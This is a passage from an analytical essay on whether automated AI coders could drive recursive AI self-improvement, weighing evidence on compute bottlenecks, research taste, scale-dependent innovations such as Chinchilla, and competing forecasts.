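If labour and experiment compute both grow tenfold, progress also becomes ten times faster. Labour alone would have made it 3.5 times faster, because 10^0.55 is about 3.5. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of the speedup and compute for 45%. 55% of METR's 80% is 44%, which agrees with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI caused less than half of the acceleration.

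The argument relies on an assumption about how Anthropic would behave, so better data on its experiment compute could change the answer. But the point about inputs is sound. An automated coder with ten times the output and the same number of chips gives a 3.5-fold speed-up. For a tenfold speed-up, the remaining factor of almost three has to come from hardware.

### Could the loop sustain itself?

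Even a real doubling would not show that AI progress can keep accelerating by itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) accepts that AI is helping to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam argues that ideas get harder to find, so labs need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace, and better AI may only be enough to do that.

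He wrote this in September, before METR's findings, which allow a rough comparison. If progress doubled and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI is responsible for 0.8 of every 2 units of current progress, or 40%. With Tadepalli's lower share, it is less than 25%. A process that needed no growth in chips or staff would have to get all of its progress from AI, so the feedback would have to be 2.5 times stronger on METR's figure and more than 4 times stronger on Tadepalli's.

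This calculation ignores delays and assumes that past progress would have continued unchanged without AI, so it can't replace a proper model. It still suggests that the feedback is stronger than Naam estimated, but not strong enough. The feedback is also growing. If Claude's share of the work rose from under 1% to 26% in six months, a measurement from September is a poor guide to the following year.

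METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, which readers would most need to see because Naam's main objection is about diminishing returns.

### Can a persistent search find new ideas?

AI systems may not need human originality if they can find new methods by trying enough of them. In May, Clark had only modest evidence that they could. Mathematicians had used a Google model on about 700 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and got 13 solutions, one of which they judged interesting. In November, Patel reported that an AI system had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, in 88 hours.

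Patel accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's criticism that there is very little evidence that AI systems can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics, but replies that AI systems solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He thinks the limitation matters even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand, so settling many conjectures is worth little to them unless it leads to new theory. AI labs mostly want a recipe that trains a better model, and they will use one even if nobody understands it.

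Greenblatt gives another reason for optimism. Someone trying to train a model twice as fast can see when they are halfway there, whereas someone trying to prove a theorem often can't tell whether they are close. Labs can therefore train AI systems on many small research tasks, such as training a tiny language model on eight chips, and reward every improvement. He expects the skills to carry over to real research fairly well, though not perfectly.

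He also told the Dwarkesh Podcast that innovations in machine learning usually stack without interfering. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest otherwise. The refinements that separate their modern transformer from an older-style one would have given a 3.5× gain if their individual gains multiplied, but together they gave only 1.3×. Sanderson and colleagues found much less overlap between gains when they added three changes to an old model. If overlap is common in modern models, a search that scores each change separately will overestimate total progress, so it also has to test combinations, which takes more compute.

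The AI researcher Cindy Wu raised a different problem, that someone has to define a good metric before an AI system can optimize for it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning fuzzy goals into metrics that a system can't game. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replied that good metrics already exist. In pretraining, the loss on text the model hasn't seen is itself the goal. For more general abilities, he suggests measuring how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system trained only on text from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

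Patel also argues that improvements in learning methods tend to be general, so a narrow test can reveal them. The transformer supports his argument, since its inventors were trying to improve translation and the same design also worked well for predicting text and generating images. But a narrow test can also favour changes that don't generalise. Narang and colleagues found that most published modifications to the transformer did not help in a different codebase, although each had presumably looked good to the people who published it. An automated search could produce such false improvements far faster than people do.

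The transformer is probably the best example of an idea that a search could have found. Nearly all the parts existed, and a standard translation score measured success. Douglas thinks researchers could have built it earlier, which suggests that they weren't missing a concept. A system that tried many ways of combining attention with other layers might well have tried attention alone. But to find that one success, a search would also have to test the combinations that fail, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of parts.

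### Coders and researchers

Choosing among those combinations takes research taste, the skill of judging which ideas and experiments are worth trying. For this reason, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, treats automating coding and automating research as separate milestones. An automated coder can replace a lab's programmers, while an automated researcher can also replace the people who decide what to test and interpret the results.

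How much automated coders alone could speed up research depends on how much of the work is coding. Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and half on everything else, and one kind of work can't substitute for the other. Even if coding became instant, research would go only twice as fast. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, used this kind of limit to estimate how much AI has sped up Anthropic's staff, though others at METR disagree with his conclusion. Under the same assumptions, researchers could not usefully produce more than twice as much code as before. Anthropic has reported a much larger increase.

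The increase could mean that AI also speeds up work other than coding. But code now takes so little effort to write that people may write more of it for each useful result. A reader of Kwa's post suggested that teams now test more ideas in code and find good ones about as often as before. The amount of code a team writes is therefore a poor guide to how much it improves its methods.

Greenblatt doubts that AI systems mainly lack deep insight, and machine learning seems to him shallow compared with mathematics. Patel had offered scaling laws as an idea that would be hard for AI to reach, because someone has to wonder how to divide compute between parameters and text before any test exists. Greenblatt replied that anyone can explain scaling laws quickly. But an idea that is easy to explain may still be hard to think of. The Kaplan rule was easy to state, yet labs followed it for two years before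 someone checked it properly.

Greenblatt thinks AI systems do lack taste in the details of experiments, such as which settings will work and what a strange result probably means. He says they already match mediocre machine-learning researchers, but that such researchers aren't very useful. He gives reasoning models as an example. He thinks a lab could have got interesting results in maths by training GPT-3 with reinforcement learning on its chains of thought, years before anyone did. In his view, people had the idea but got the details wrong, and they had more promising things to try.

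This account fits poorly with both Clark's picture and the view that progress depends on brilliant ideas. If small details held reasoning models back, good engineering was decisive, but judgement had to guide it. A system that can write any program on request could still spend months on the wrong settings. In the loop of scaling and fixing, somebody has to work out why a run has failed, and a lab may use much of its taste in that step.

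Many people were trying to crack reasoning in 2022, so Patel asked why progress had not been faster if clever people could contribute so easily. Greenblatt answered that bugs slowed them down, and that compute lets researchers succeed despite imperfect settings. Automated coders would help a lot with the bugs. He expects AI systems to become good at finding them, because a lab can insert a bug into a training program and reward the system for spotting it.

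John Schulman is more cautious, since he sees judgement and self-checking as the bottlenecks. In the discussion Patel hosted in September, he described a cycle in which people are amazed by a new model, decide it is general AI, and find it dumb after a month or so. Each model catches up with people in some areas, and the remaining weak points then limit the process. Charlie O'Neill thought the answer depends on how far the current recipe, the transformer plus reinforcement learning, is from the best learner that could run on a chip. If the distance is large, a system that only refines the current recipe could spend years on small gains and miss the big one.

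### When small experiments miss the gain

An automated coder can write a thousand variations of a training method in an afternoon, but testing them still takes compute. This is a serious problem if the most valuable innovations help more as compute grows, because small experiments can lead researchers to underestimate them.

Suppose a new method is as efficient as the old one at 10^21 FLOP, and its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, as the transformer's roughly does. At 10^20 FLOP it needs twice as much compute as the old method, so a researcher who tested it there would reject it. At 10^23 FLOP it is 4 times as efficient, and at 10^26 it is 32 times as efficient. A lab with 10^26 FLOP for experiments could run a million tests at 10^20 FLOP or a thousand at 10^23, where the gain is visible. More ideas and faster programming don't change this trade-off.

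Whether small experiments miss a real innovation depends on the scale at which it starts to help. The transformer overtakes the LSTM at a size far below that of any serious experiment, so even small experiments could detect its advantage, which grew with scale.

The Chinchilla correction was much harder to see. At 3 × 10^21 FLOP, the gap in loss between the two recipes is about 0.02, roughly the same as the random variation between runs. To separate the recipes reliably (by three standard errors), a lab would need about 18 runs of each. Those 36 runs would use about 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute that trained GPT-3. A good researcher would use less compute by fitting whole curves, but would still need some large runs.

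The 2022 study underrated mixture-of-experts models because it trained every model on the same amount of text, a mistake that extra compute alone would not have corrected.

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Peter Barnett catalogued 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the compute that went into developing each. About half could have been developed with no more total compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with only eight H100 chips. He concludes that limiting compute would probably not slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among the innovations that used significant resources, the compute required doubled every year.

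Barnett's finding supports the case for automated coders, since AI systems could make many improvements with hardware that any large company can afford. But a count gives a 1.1× improvement the same weight as a 100× improvement. The transformer, a very large gain, would fall under the GPT-2 limit, because its larger version took about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to train, roughly a hundredth of GPT-2's compute. The Chinchilla study produced a smaller gain but would exceed the limit, since a single run at its larger budgets used more compute than GPT-2 did.

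The yearly doubling matters more for the future than for the past. Labs' compute has been growing about fourfold or fivefold a year, so they have been able to meet the rising requirement. If compute stopped growing and the requirement kept doubling, the same innovation would take up 32 times as much of a lab's compute after five years.

### Does more compute replace taste?

In notes for Forethought, James Tillman responds to the worry about hidden gains. He argues that as training runs get bigger, a scale-dependent innovation beats the old method by more, so researchers are more likely to notice it even if they implement it badly or compare it with a very well-tuned rival. An innovation that gives a 3× gain today might give a 100× gain when someone finds it later. He argues that additional compute therefore allows more experiments and also reduces the taste needed to recognise a good idea.

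The reply works well as long as compute keeps growing. It gives much less support to the view that AI systems will accelerate progress on a fixed stock of chips. With fixed chips, the largest training runs stop growing, and researchers gradually use up the improvements they can find at that size. Tillman draws no firm conclusion about the pace. Past gains at fixed compute were slower than the headline rates, which suggests slower progress. But each increase in training run size makes new improvements possible, and nobody knows how much the next ones will add. If automated research began when labs could already train with 10^32 FLOP, automated researchers might find many methods that don't work at 10^27.

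Labs can also make the frontier model smaller. Greenblatt thinks they already do this to get more rounds of experiments. He points out that the price per token has risen less since GPT-4 than several years of scaling would suggest. A lab that trains smaller models gives up some performance but learns faster, and its test runs are closer in size to the model it releases. This would make automated research more effective, but the lab would lose some of the gain from innovations that need scale.

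Greenblatt still considers decisions about large experiments the hardest part of AI research to verify and the most likely place for AI systems to fail. A lab gets only a few attempts at a frontier-sized run, so an AI system can't learn by trying thousands of them. He thinks skills from smaller experiments will transfer well enough. That is a prediction about how AI systems generalise, which the history of algorithmic progress can't confirm or refute.

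AI labour also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. Patel reports that the top 10% of OpenAI's researchers by AI use each went from using about $1,000 of coding agents a day at the start of the summer of 2026 to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Over 250 working days, $7,000 a day comes to $1.75 million per researcher. If automated coders replaced the researchers entirely, a lab would have to divide its chips between thinking up experiments and running them.

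The disagreement about chips explains much of the gap between forecasts. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks it slightly more likely than not that labs will fully automate AI research in 2027, and that progress will then probably accelerate a lot. Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind says they differ mainly over whether AI systems could improve AI many times over with a fixed pool of compute and data. He gives that a 10–20% chance within three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more than 50% likely.

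### Four readings of the record

Whether automated coders would be enough depends on how one interprets the history of AI progress. In the table, "enough" means matching the recent pace of improvement in methods while compute keeps growing and nobody chooses the experiments.

| Reading of history | Evidence for it | Are automated coders enough? | What would limit progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many small gains | Refinements since 2018, better data, systems engineering | Mostly yes, because each gain has a clear test | Overlap between gains, and ceilings on engineering |
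| A few ideas, cheap to find | The transformer, whose parts existed and whose final training runs were small | Probably, if a broad search replaces judgement about what to try | How many such ideas remain |
| A few ideas that need large experiments | Chinchilla scaling, whose gain barely shows below 10^22 FLOP | Only with enough chips for large tests | Experiment compute |
| A few ideas that need taste | The decisions to drop recurrence and to doubt Kaplan's rule | No, a lab would also need automated researchers | Judgement about what to test |
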